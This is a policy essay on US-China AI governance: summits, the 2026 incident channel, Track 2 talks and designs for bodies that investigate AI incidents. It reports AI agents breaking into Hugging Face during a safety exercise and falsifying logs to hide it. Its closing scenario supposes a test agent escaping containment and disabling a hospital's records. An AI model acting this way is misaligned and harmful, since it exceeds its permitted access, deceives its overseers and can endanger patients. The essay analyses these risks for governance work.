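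Later meetings were less harmonious. The table shows whether each power signed each meeting's main government declaration. It also covers a separate series of summits on military AI.

| Meeting | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 (military) | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military) | Signed | Did not sign |
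| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 (military) | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

The United States and China took the same position at four of the seven meetings, so rivalry alone can't explain their choices. Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 explains a good deal. The United States signed all four declarations before then, but only one of the three since.

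In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI and against working with authoritarian governments. The United States refused to sign the declaration. Britain also refused, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. France, Germany and Japan signed alongside China. The split did not follow alliances, which is mildly encouraging for the second test. It is weak evidence, though, because the declaration did not judge or bind any country, so an American ally could sign it without taking China's side on anything important.

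The choice of forum may sometimes matter more than the content. The declaration on military AI that China declined to sign in Seoul in September 2024 included a passage on keeping human control over nuclear weapons decisions. Two months later in Lima, Presidents Xi and Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have objected to other parts of the Seoul text, but it accepted a very similar position in private talks with its main rival after declining to endorse it at a meeting of about ninety countries.

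The United States and China have also supported each other's AI resolutions in the UN General Assembly. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, and neither required its supporters to do anything specific.

### The institutes drop the word "safety"

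The network of national AI institutes does more technical work than the summits. It shows how a forum adapts when its most powerful member, the United States, changes government. But it began in November 2024 without China, so it offers no evidence of how the two rivals behave as members.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the members of the international network of institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Dropping the word "safety" probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. It may even have been sensible to narrow the network's focus, because institutes can compare measurements without agreeing on what governments should do about them.

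Governments can still use measurements in the rivalry. In September 2025 the American institute published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The testers found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the report showed "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Lutnick, who is responsible for promoting American technology, oversees the institute, and Chinese officials had no part in the test and no way to contest it. The finding may well be right, but a finding produced this way can't pass the second test.

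### The UN bodies and China's proposed organisation

The General Assembly created its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, so the United States did not block them. The next month, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Yet the day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted an AI verification system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. His government objected more to being governed by an international body than to cooperating on a particular danger.

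In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour. The panel includes two Americans and two Chinese. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the US vote did not remove the Americans. The panel can therefore continue over a great power's objection, as the climate talks have done.

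But the panel's authority is narrow. Under the founding resolution, it is to produce a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe any. The resolution also schedules sessions of the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Even if the panel reported that a certain type of model was dangerous, governments would still have to argue about whose models belonged to that type.

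China's World AI Cooperation Organization has even less of a record to judge. Li Qiang presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with developing countries, and it could help with both. Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025. But the United States is unlikely to join while it opposes global governance of AI, and without US membership the organisation would have trouble handling a dispute between the two countries. If China referred an American incident to it, Washington would probably treat any finding as China's own.

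Trump took the same position in Shenzhen in November 2026, although he was less dismissive of the danger than his attack on regulation suggested. In remarks reported by Interfax-Ukraine, he called AI almost entirely good but said it had some bad elements that needed very careful management.

### The case that governments are converging

One study found much less fragmentation than this record would suggest. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) describes how researchers at the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies over a decade. They found that very different bodies had arrived at similar priorities, including data protection, accountability for automated decisions, help for workers and cooperation on security. The researchers had expected the institutions to split along geopolitical lines.

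The bodies often pursue the same aim by different means, which Turobov calls functional equivalence. His example is transparency. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC stresses that officials should authorise a system before anyone uses it. The Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union asks for explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 group of large economies relies on common principles. People can examine and challenge a decision under any of these rules, even though the rules look incompatible. Governments could therefore cooperate without adopting the same law.

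Turobov also argues that this kind of agreement should last longer than a negotiated one. Governments arrived at it because they faced similar problems, so it doesn't depend on their staying on good terms, and no foreign minister can suspend it. If a quarrel closes one forum, others remain open. He makes a stronger claim about the G20, saying its members have deliberately tried to insulate AI governance from geopolitical tension.

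The study is good evidence that rivalry has not split all AI policy into two camps, but it is weaker evidence about safety disputes. The United States and China sit together in only four of the eight bodies Turobov names: the UN, the World Trade Organization, APEC and the G20. The United States, but not China, belongs to NATO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and neither country belongs to ASEAN or the African Union. Agreement between NATO's documents and the African Union's doesn't show that the two rivals can settle disputes.

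The choice of documents also favours finding agreement. Most of these bodies work by consensus, so a priority that a member strongly opposed would be unlikely to appear in their texts. If ten governments each have ten priorities but share only four, their consensus documents will list those four and look alike, even if the governments disagree strongly about the other six. Most of the subjects that Turobov recommends for cooperation, such as climate adaptation, health, education and farming, carry little risk of changing who leads in AI, but cybersecurity, which he also recommends, is an exception.

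Later events have weakened his G20 example. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg over South Africa's treatment of its white minority. The other members adopted a declaration that covered AI. The work continued, as the first test requires, but one of the two main AI powers was absent because of a dispute unrelated to AI.

Even if American and Chinese officials both sincerely believed in accountability and security cooperation, they would still need someone to call if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese server.

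### From Geneva to the incident channel

The United States and China first held official talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two governments issued no joint statement and did not hold a second meeting before Biden left office.

On paper, the Geneva meeting was fairly well insulated from the wider rivalry, because its agenda was limited to AI and diplomats rather than trade negotiators led the Chinese side. The delegates still brought in the chip dispute, because it overlaps with AI. No schedule required further meetings, so the talks could lapse without either side suspending them.

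The next attempt began inside trade negotiations. American and Chinese teams held their first AI dialogue during their eighth round of economic consultations, which took place in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the trade talks, would set up the AI dialogue under the same mechanism. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* reports that they had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security.

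Trump and Xi endorsed the result at their Washington summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical apart from the name for the technology. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council described an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents.

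The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry replied that it valued the American position and respected the wording, Lianhe Zaobao reported, but it continued to use the term "AI". The two governments could not agree on a name for the technology, even though terminology should be the easiest subject to keep separate from their rivalry. Publishing separate texts was an easy way around that disagreement, but it would be a poor way to define an incident, because each government could follow its own definition and accuse the other of failing to report.

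Neither announcement explains which incidents qualify or what a warning must contain, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different events in mind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report an accident quickly, before the other side mistakes it for an attack, but not to report an attack it ordered. A channel can therefore probably help only with accidents and attacks by criminals.

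Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda in New York on 10 November than the September texts suggest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. In the same speech he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

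At the Shenzhen summit nine days later, according to Bessent, the two governments also promised to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and wants AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no military agreement. The leaders may have agreed on more than Xinhua reported, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific commitment. If the governments disagree about whether one of them has kept the promise, they will first have to establish what they agreed to.

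The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had scheduled the November exchange for the 27th and were preparing it under the trade mechanism. Public reports had confirmed the date, but not that the session took place.

### Tariffs, pandas and the incident channel

The AI agreement was the seventh item on China's list of results from the September summit, between cooperation against drugs and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) also lists Iran, the two countries' alliance in the Second World War, and the tariff cuts. The Greek site InfoCom reports that the package includes a board where officials will discuss investment opportunities and obstacles. It also describes continuing work on American concerns about rare earth shortages.

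The published texts do not make incident warnings depend on tariff cuts. But the governments have given AI and trade the same lead negotiators and the same mechanism, so they could easily link the two later. If China walked out of the trade talks, the AI dialogue would lose its Chinese lead negotiator and its scheduled meetings, even if nobody in Beijing wanted to harm it.

The chip dispute is already closely tied to the AI dialogue between the two countries. On 6 November, Vice Premier He complained about new American economic restrictions in a video call with Bessent and the US trade representative, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). The published summary of the call does not mention AI. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips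 and servers. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent was therefore leading the AI dialogue with China while his department helped write the new restrictions.

China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) noted. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. Yet three days after the rule came out, Xi called for more cooperation on AI safety. This was during an American spying scandal over the chip company Nvidia, in which China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. The dialogue survived both shocks for at least a few days, which is the best evidence so far that it is somewhat insulated from the wider rivalry.

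Xi may have had another motive. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing wants to preserve its relationship with Trump because it sees him as the best hope of stopping further chip controls. If she is right, China stayed friendly on AI safety partly to get a better result on chips, so it did not keep the two issues separate. If the controls kept tightening, the same reasoning could lead China to stop the dialogue.

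Both explanations fit what happened in November, and Trump and Xi's friendly relations make it harder to tell which is right. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but he has only two years left in office. If the channel works only while the two leaders get along, it has not passed the first test.

Being part of a package may also help the AI dialogue. The Geneva talks had their own agenda and were held once, while the trade teams have met for eight rounds and have strong reasons to meet again. The AI talks can benefit from that regularity. Their leaders on both sides can also speak for their governments on more than technical questions. A government reluctant to risk the tariff cuts might also be reluctant to abandon the AI channel, which is the enforcement argument for linkage. Two attempts are far too few to show that the package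 makes the difference, since the political situation also changed between 2024 and 2026.

However, the package exposes the dialogue to more deadlines. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November, the same date that United Daily News gave for the AI session. The wider trade truce runs out in January. If the two governments let it lapse but kept holding the AI dialogue, that would be much stronger evidence that the dialogue is insulated from their rivalry than anything from their friendlier months.

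### What each side fears from the talks

Chinese officials have worried for years that American safety proposals might help contain China. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development, and using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to create barriers. The Chinese complaint in Geneva followed the same reasoning.

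Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could add to the suspicion. Chinese experts would be describing their models in a dialogue whose American leader heads a department that helps write the chip rules. An honest answer about a powerful new model could become an argument for tighter controls. The United States might never use it that way, but Chinese officials would be careless to ignore the possibility.

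American officials fear losing their lead in AI. After the September summit, Trump said the United States did not want to "integrate" its AI programme with China's and wanted to keep its technological advantage, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China shared this position, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi put more emphasis on managing AI and keeping it under human control.

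Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the competition makes cooperation particularly difficult because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A country with a safe lead might not mind a joint limit, and one with no hope of catching up might welcome it, but when the gap is small, each side suspects that any rule will decide who wins. McGuire said September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, although he thought talking could still build some confidence.

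The incident channel raises these fears less than the rest of the dialogue does, so it has a better chance of lasting. But Paul Triolo told VOA that whether it lasts would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

### The experts who kept meeting

Unofficial talks have been steadier. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019, when the United States and China were already in a trade war. The dialogue continued through the pandemic and after China suspended official talks on several subjects, including climate, in August 2022. In 2024 the participants published a joint glossary of AI terms, a project that carried little risk for either side.

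The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere since October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The scientists met in Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks, and in Venice that September, when the official talks had stalled. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025, after the United States had stopped signing most AI declarations.

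The usual explanation is that Track 2 participants speak only for themselves. A government can let a professor attend without appearing to reward a rival, and can disown whatever the professor says. The same participants can also return year after year, while an American election replaces many officials. Neither government would gain much leverage by cancelling these meetings.

These talks are not entirely free of politics. Chinese academics often need official approval to travel or to discuss sensitive subjects with foreigners, so their attendance shows both that the scientists want the talks and that Beijing tolerates them. Beijing might not tolerate a meeting that tried to establish who caused a particular incident.

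The harder objection is that these dialogues survive because they bind no one. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists proposed several red lines, including one against AI systems that carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own. In July 2026, according to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. It is debatable whether the harm was serious enough to cross the scientists' line, but their proposal obliged nobody to investigate, warn another government or stop.

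Track 2 talks could plausibly be defended as a way to prepare ideas and contacts for officials to use, rather than to bind anyone. They do overlap with official talks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on a Brookings discussion held two weeks after the September summit. But on this view, the value of Track 2 talks depends on whether governments use their work, and so far governments have been slow to do so. Two years after American and Chinese experts published their shared glossary, their governments announced a dialogue under two different names.

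## Designs for insulating an AI governance body

Governments have not yet built the kind of body they would need to investigate an AI incident between rivals. Researchers have suggested many features for one, each of which protects mainly against one or two linkage routes. Each feature also has a drawback, usually less authority, slower work or a lower chance of a larger deal.

### Deciding what the body may discuss

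A narrow remit mostly protects a forum against bargaining. If members have agreed in writing that the forum deals only with certain dangers, its chair can rule a question about tariffs out of order without taking a side on tariffs. The agreement should also list excluded subjects, because people can describe almost anything to do with AI as a safety matter.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion article republished by GCSP, a Geneva security centre, describes four risks that very different governments already recognise: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators can't control. The article favours limiting rules to these risks, and to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations and are far more capable than earlier ones. South Korean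 and Chinese documents already use a figure near the lower end of that range.

Loss of control is the most disputed of the four, but Beijing may be taking it more seriously. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Some readers see the warning as the journal's own view, not a change of policy.

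Chinese experts have also asked for limits on the agenda. One, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China, wants talks about high-risk issues such as cyberattacks and nuclear command, but warns against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification for securitizing civilian AI". She does not want open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange to be treated as security issues. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, suggests organising the US-China dialogue around malfunctions, systemic risks and misuse by non-state actors.

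The systemic category could reintroduce the rivalry. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, includes in this category the danger of depending on a few companies for AI models. A Chinese delegate could reasonably argue that depending on a few companies for chips belongs there too.

Excluding military AI, as the UN bodies do, keeps out the subject on which suspicion is worst. It also prevents the forum from examining any incident caused by an AI agent working for an army.

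A narrow remit also limits what members can bargain with. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), by Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal, conjectures that states give an institution a wider scope when they disagree about how to divide the gains, or when members would be tempted to cheat. Extra issues give them something to trade in the first case and something to withhold from cheaters in the second. Rivals in AI have both problems, so they may not want the narrow body that would best insulate their disputes. And as the Arctic Council's suspension showed, a narrow remit does not protect a body from retaliation.

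### Scientists, officials and the gap between them

Separating scientific assessment from negotiation reduces mistrust. Experts can describe what a type of system does before anyone knows which government the finding will help. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Klein and Patrick (2024) list four functions that different institutions could carry out: scientific knowledge, setting norms and standards, sharing AI's benefits, and collective security. The UN's scientific panel already separates assessment from negotiation. Under this design, however, governments can praise an assessment and then ignore it.

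Governments also control many of the people who do the testing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of the American AI institute four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the institute to pause publication of its model evaluations. China's nearest counterpart is a network of existing institutions, and the network itself doesn't test models. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, so the chip and technology dispute already affects who could attend a technical meeting.

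Standing officials who meet on a fixed calendar make retaliation slightly harder, because a minister has to cancel a scheduled meeting. Talks without a calendar can lapse, as the Geneva talks did. Regular contact also reduces mistrust, because officials learn how their counterparts behave and what their messages normally look like. The American and Soviet navies got both benefits from their annual reviews.

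Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts from government agencies meet frequently to exchange information and research, without negotiating concessions. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, a more elaborate plan published in the China newsletter Sinocism, suggests quarterly meetings, with working groups that continue between them. The newsletter's author says he drafted the plan with the AI model Astra.

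Bill would put Bessent and He Lifeng in charge, partly to connect AI risks with the broader economic relationship. That would give the talks authority, but it would also make it easier to tie AI safety to other disputes. Although he presents the plan as narrow, its agenda covers financial stability, job losses and crime as well as nuclear command and biological catastrophe.

The choice of leaders matters because of what the Asia Society calls the expertise-authority gap. In both countries, experts in testing advanced models mostly can't make decisions, and most decision-makers don't understand the testing. China's foreign ministry, for example, represents the country in AI talks but lacks the rank and budget to direct the ministries and security agencies that manage AI. The American institute has working relationships with leading developers but can't stop them from releasing a model.

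The Asia Society blames this gap for the end of the Geneva talks, where generalist diplomats and White House national security staff led the American side. This is plausible, but the talks lapsed with a change of president, and the new administration might well have dropped them even if many engineers had attended.

Its remedy is to build the dialogue in layers over at least one to two years. Technical bodies would compare evaluations, security and diplomatic officials would supervise them, and both would start with a few narrow measures. Biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject for technical exchange, since neither government wants third parties to gain those capabilities. The US nuclear security agency and national laboratories have been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, so the American side has people with relevant experience.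 Cybersecurity is more awkward because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure.

Separating technical work from ministerial talks could improve insulation if the technical layer kept working after ministers stopped speaking. But the experts would then lose access to ministers' authority when they most needed it. The two governments could partly solve this by giving technical officials a few powers in advance, such as permission to send a warning without asking a minister.

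### Establishing facts without an accusation

When a government has to request an investigation, the request sounds like an accusation, and other members take sides by supporting or opposing it. An inquiry that starts automatically avoids both problems, so it helps limit both mistrust and the spread of disputes through alliances. It also saves the time spent negotiating terms, which took Britain and Russia five weeks for the Dogger Bank inquiry.

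Banking regulators already use automatic triggers. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how regulators began scoring the world's most important banks after the 2007–08 financial crisis. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues propose red lines that governments agree on beforehand, so that crossing one activates a procedure such as threat reporting. A fact-finding commission would go further by requiring a rival to give outsiders access to evidence.

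The trigger for an inquiry is hard to define. GCSP suggests counting events such as the theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, and a significant loss of control, with a report due within about 72 hours. But investigators may need weeks to find out whether an attack was autonomous. If an inquiry can start only once everyone agrees on the cause, it will start too late to be useful. A trigger based on visible harm would work better, for instance when a hospital loses its records for six hours and the evidence points to an AI system in another member state.

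A low damage threshold would produce many pointless inquiries, while a high one would encourage governments to argue that the damage fell just short. Companies also have to tell their own governments what happened. Triolo told VOA that both countries would need domestic reporting systems for serious incidents before they could agree on when to warn each other.

When a safety dispute and the wider rivalry share subject matter, confidentiality rules help by limiting what a rival learns from an inquiry. They work best when investigators never receive the secret. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be running an undeclared training job. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is calculating.

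An incident inquiry would need more than that, because it depends on the agent's logs. The commission could publish its conclusion and keep the logs sealed, but outsiders would have to trust the commissioners, and many in the injured country wouldn't. The rules can also be secret. An American executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary review of powerful models but classifies the benchmark that decides which models it covers. If an international trigger depended on that benchmark, China could not tell whether the United States had failed to report something.

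### Making it harder to walk away

A notice period for withdrawal is the most direct defence against retaliation. Designers of AI forums have mostly concentrated on how to start talks, so the precedents come from arms control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires states to give three months' notice before withdrawing. A government can still announce its departure on the day of a crisis, which may be all that its public demands, but it keeps attending while anger subsides.

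A three-month notice period might be too short. China's suspension of climate talks in 2022 lasted 101 days, from 5 August until Xi and Biden met in Bali. A 90-day notice period would have expired eleven days before that meeting. A 120-day period would have outlasted the suspension but not the fifteen-month freeze of the hotline.

No clause can make an angry government cooperate. The government could send a junior official with orders to say nothing, or offer to cancel its notice in return for a concession elsewhere, which would turn retaliation into bargaining. Long notice periods may also deter governments from joining.

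A neutral host helps against the alliance route, mainly because no rival then controls the building, the visas or the staff. Bill prefers Switzerland. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht lists Switzerland, Germany, Qatar and India as countries with a history of hosting or helping negotiations, but thinks such governments know too little about AI to be much use yet. Germany is an American ally and India has its own rivalry with China, so the United States and China would not both accept every country on his list.

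Independent funding protects a body from a member that stops paying. If the United States and China each contributed a quarter of the budget and one of them stopped, a reserve equal to half a year's spending would cover the gap for two years. But the body could never match the budgets of the companies it investigated. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major laboratories spend in a week. The body could afford a few dozen good investigators, but would have to rely on developers for logs and computers.

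In *Organizational Progeny* (2014), the political scientist Tana Johnson found that when staff of existing international organisations help design a new one, governments tend to end up with fewer ways to control it. UN officials could therefore probably design a more independent AI body than diplomats would. But the United States objects to international control of AI, and it has less reason to join a body it can't control.

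### One body or several

Governments could put all these features into one organisation or spread them across many. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked at the history of trade and environmental agreements and found good arguments for both approaches.

A central body has more power than separate ones. The WTO became so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A weak AI safety forum might likewise avoid any recommendation that touched trade. Without a central authority, separate bodies can also work against one another. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of gases called HFCs from 1987 even though they heat the climate. Governments only agreed to fix this in 2016, with the Kigali Amendment. A single body also saves poorer countries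 the expense of attending many meetings.

However, central institutions are slow to create. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26% tariff cut in eight months, but the round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree a 38% cut among 125 parties. Central institutions are also brittle, because everything depends on one organisation, and its public failure may discredit later and better attempts. Governments must also choose between wide membership and strict rules. Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design matters more than the degree of centralisation, and that a bad central body could be worse than none.

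Klein and Patrick expect many overlapping institutions, which political scientists call a regime complex. Membership can differ by subject, so the United States and China could discuss biological weapons in one forum while allies discuss military AI in another. If a crisis closes one forum, the others may survive.

This protection against retaliation is easy to overestimate because one decision can suspend several forums at once. If each of three forums has a 20% chance of suspension in a crisis, and the suspensions are independent, the chance of losing all three is under 1%. If one leader decides for all three together, the chance is still 20%. China's simultaneous suspensions in August 2022 look more like the second case.

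Overlap also lets dissatisfied governments shop for a friendly forum or create a competing one, Klein and Patrick warn, especially when the governments are rivals such as the United States and China. This is a particular danger in safety disputes because, after an incident, each side could take its complaint to its own friends and get its own finding, which would strengthen the alliance route. The best combination would probably be several forums for discussion and only one for establishing facts.

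### Drafting agreements before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues expect governments to agree on little until something goes badly wrong, so their Chatham House paper proposes that governments write the agreements now and keep them ready. Each draft would settle the main obligations and vocabulary, and would be divided into modules so that negotiators could pick the parts that fit the crisis. Their model is the Kigali Amendment on HFCs. American officials had a full draft years before other governments were ready to accept it, which sped up the final agreement.

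In 2007–08 banks failed in all the major economies at once, and governments responded by creating the Financial Stability Board and new international rules on bank capital. Existing central banks and finance ministries carried out most of the response, and everyone understood roughly how the panic spread. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

The second crisis was WannaCry, malicious software that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It reached over a third of English hospital trusts and cost the health service £92 million. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain, long before governments blamed a group linked to North Korea. Afterwards, Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks,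 but the attack led to very little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction.

COVID-19 did much more harm, with over 7 million officially recorded deaths, but led to few lasting international rules or institutions. Governments argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and often didn't trust the experts. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce durable rules if it hurts all major powers about equally, has a clear cause, involves trusted experts, and falls within the remit of an existing institution.

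Those conditions come from the same three cases that they explain, so they still need testing. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, which the paper mentions briefly, fits them only partly. It happened in the Soviet Union, whose government at first hid it. Yet five months later the Soviet Union and its Cold War rivals adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which they negotiated through an existing institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency. Equal harm may therefore matter less than the paper suggests. That would be good news for AI governance, because an accident with one country's AI system will often hurt another country more.

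Leicht doubts that building institutions in advance can work at all. He thinks the United States needs little from other countries on AI, so it has no reason to accept limits. Inspection would expose secrets that both powers guard, and smaller countries have neither the leverage nor the expertise to push either power. He also argues that governments keep changing their minds about how important AI is, and that each change can undo years of negotiation. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation and almost failed once heads of government started paying attention to AI.

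He expects leaders to negotiate narrow agreements in a hurry, in reaction to particular events. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is his best example, because it dealt with one danger from one country and had both American and Chinese support, although it didn't last. He also worries that hurried leaders will ignore experts, as he thinks they did at Versailles in 1919.

Events since Leicht wrote mostly support him. The incident channel of September 2026 is narrow, came out of trade bargaining and followed a summer of incidents with AI agents. But the two governments agreed to it before any catastrophe, so some preparation is possible. His objection is strongest against a treaty organisation with inspectors and a budget, and much weaker against a list of acceptable investigators or a draft definition of an incident. Leicht himself wants modular proposals ready "in the drawer".

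### Making trade depend on safety

Some researchers would link safety to trade on purpose. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an international organisation that would certify whether countries regulate AI properly. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs. Aviation already works a little like this. The United States stops airlines from adding American routes if their home country's safety oversight is too weak.

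In Belfield's chip-based version, an international agency would check each country's rules for advanced AI, and only countries that passed could import the best chips. He argues that this is practical because one to three companies control many steps in making such chips, whereas each product on the main nuclear export control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

The strongest argument for certification is that it provides an outside penalty for cheating and gives countries without advanced AI developers a reason to take part, both of which an insulated forum gives up. Certification could well work better than insulation for countries that depend on imported chips and have no major dispute with the exporters.

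The scheme is much less promising between the United States and China. Every disagreement about a certificate would immediately become a disagreement about chips, and Beijing already believes that safety is an excuse for restricting them. China would also have another reason to make its own chips, and the penalty would weaken as it succeeded. Belfield acknowledges a different weakness, that the scheme loses much of its point if developers stop needing enormous computing power to improve their models.

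Aiming penalties at companies instead of countries can partly combine the two approaches. In the domestic part of Belfield's plan, a company that refuses oversight can't accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. An international version could restrict the developer responsible for an incident without restricting its competitors in the same country. This would still link safety to trade, but it would limit how far the dispute could grow.

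### A hospital incident, day by day

An expert quoted by China Daily (2026) has called for emergency channels for use after AI-enabled attacks on critical systems, and for sharing information about threats to hospitals. Suppose a company in state A is testing whether an AI agent can find security flaws. One Monday the agent escapes its test environment and disables the records system of a hospital in state B. Ambulances have to go to other hospitals, and a patient dies on the way. Nobody in B knows that it was an accident. The table compares what might happen with and without a forum that has the features above, including a six-hour trigger and 120 days' notice.

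| Day | With the forum | Without the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B's duty officer calls a counterpart in A, who asks developers to check their agents. The records stay down for six hours, which starts an inquiry. | B traces the traffic to a data centre in A. A's foreign ministry knows nothing and denies involvement. |
| 2 | The company finds and stops the agent, then sends the hospital a list of what it changed. Most records are back by night. | The company finds and stops the agent, but its lawyers advise silence. The hospital begins rebuilding from backups. |
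| 4 | A files its written report. Three investigators from a list that both sides approved years earlier ask for the logs. | B's main ally says that A's intelligence service was probably responsible. A's partners call this a smear. |
| 10 | B's legislators demand chip restrictions. B gives notice that it will leave the forum, but keeps attending. | B suspends AI talks and restricts chip sales to A. A stops exporting a mineral that B needs. |
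| 30 | The investigators report that nobody ordered the attack and that the company had isolated its agent badly. The logs stay sealed. | A journalist reveals the company's role. A now says it was an accident, and few people in B believe it. |
| 130 | B's notice runs out. Its government decides whether to leave with the finding in front of it. | The talks are still suspended, and each side wants the other to lift its restrictions first. |

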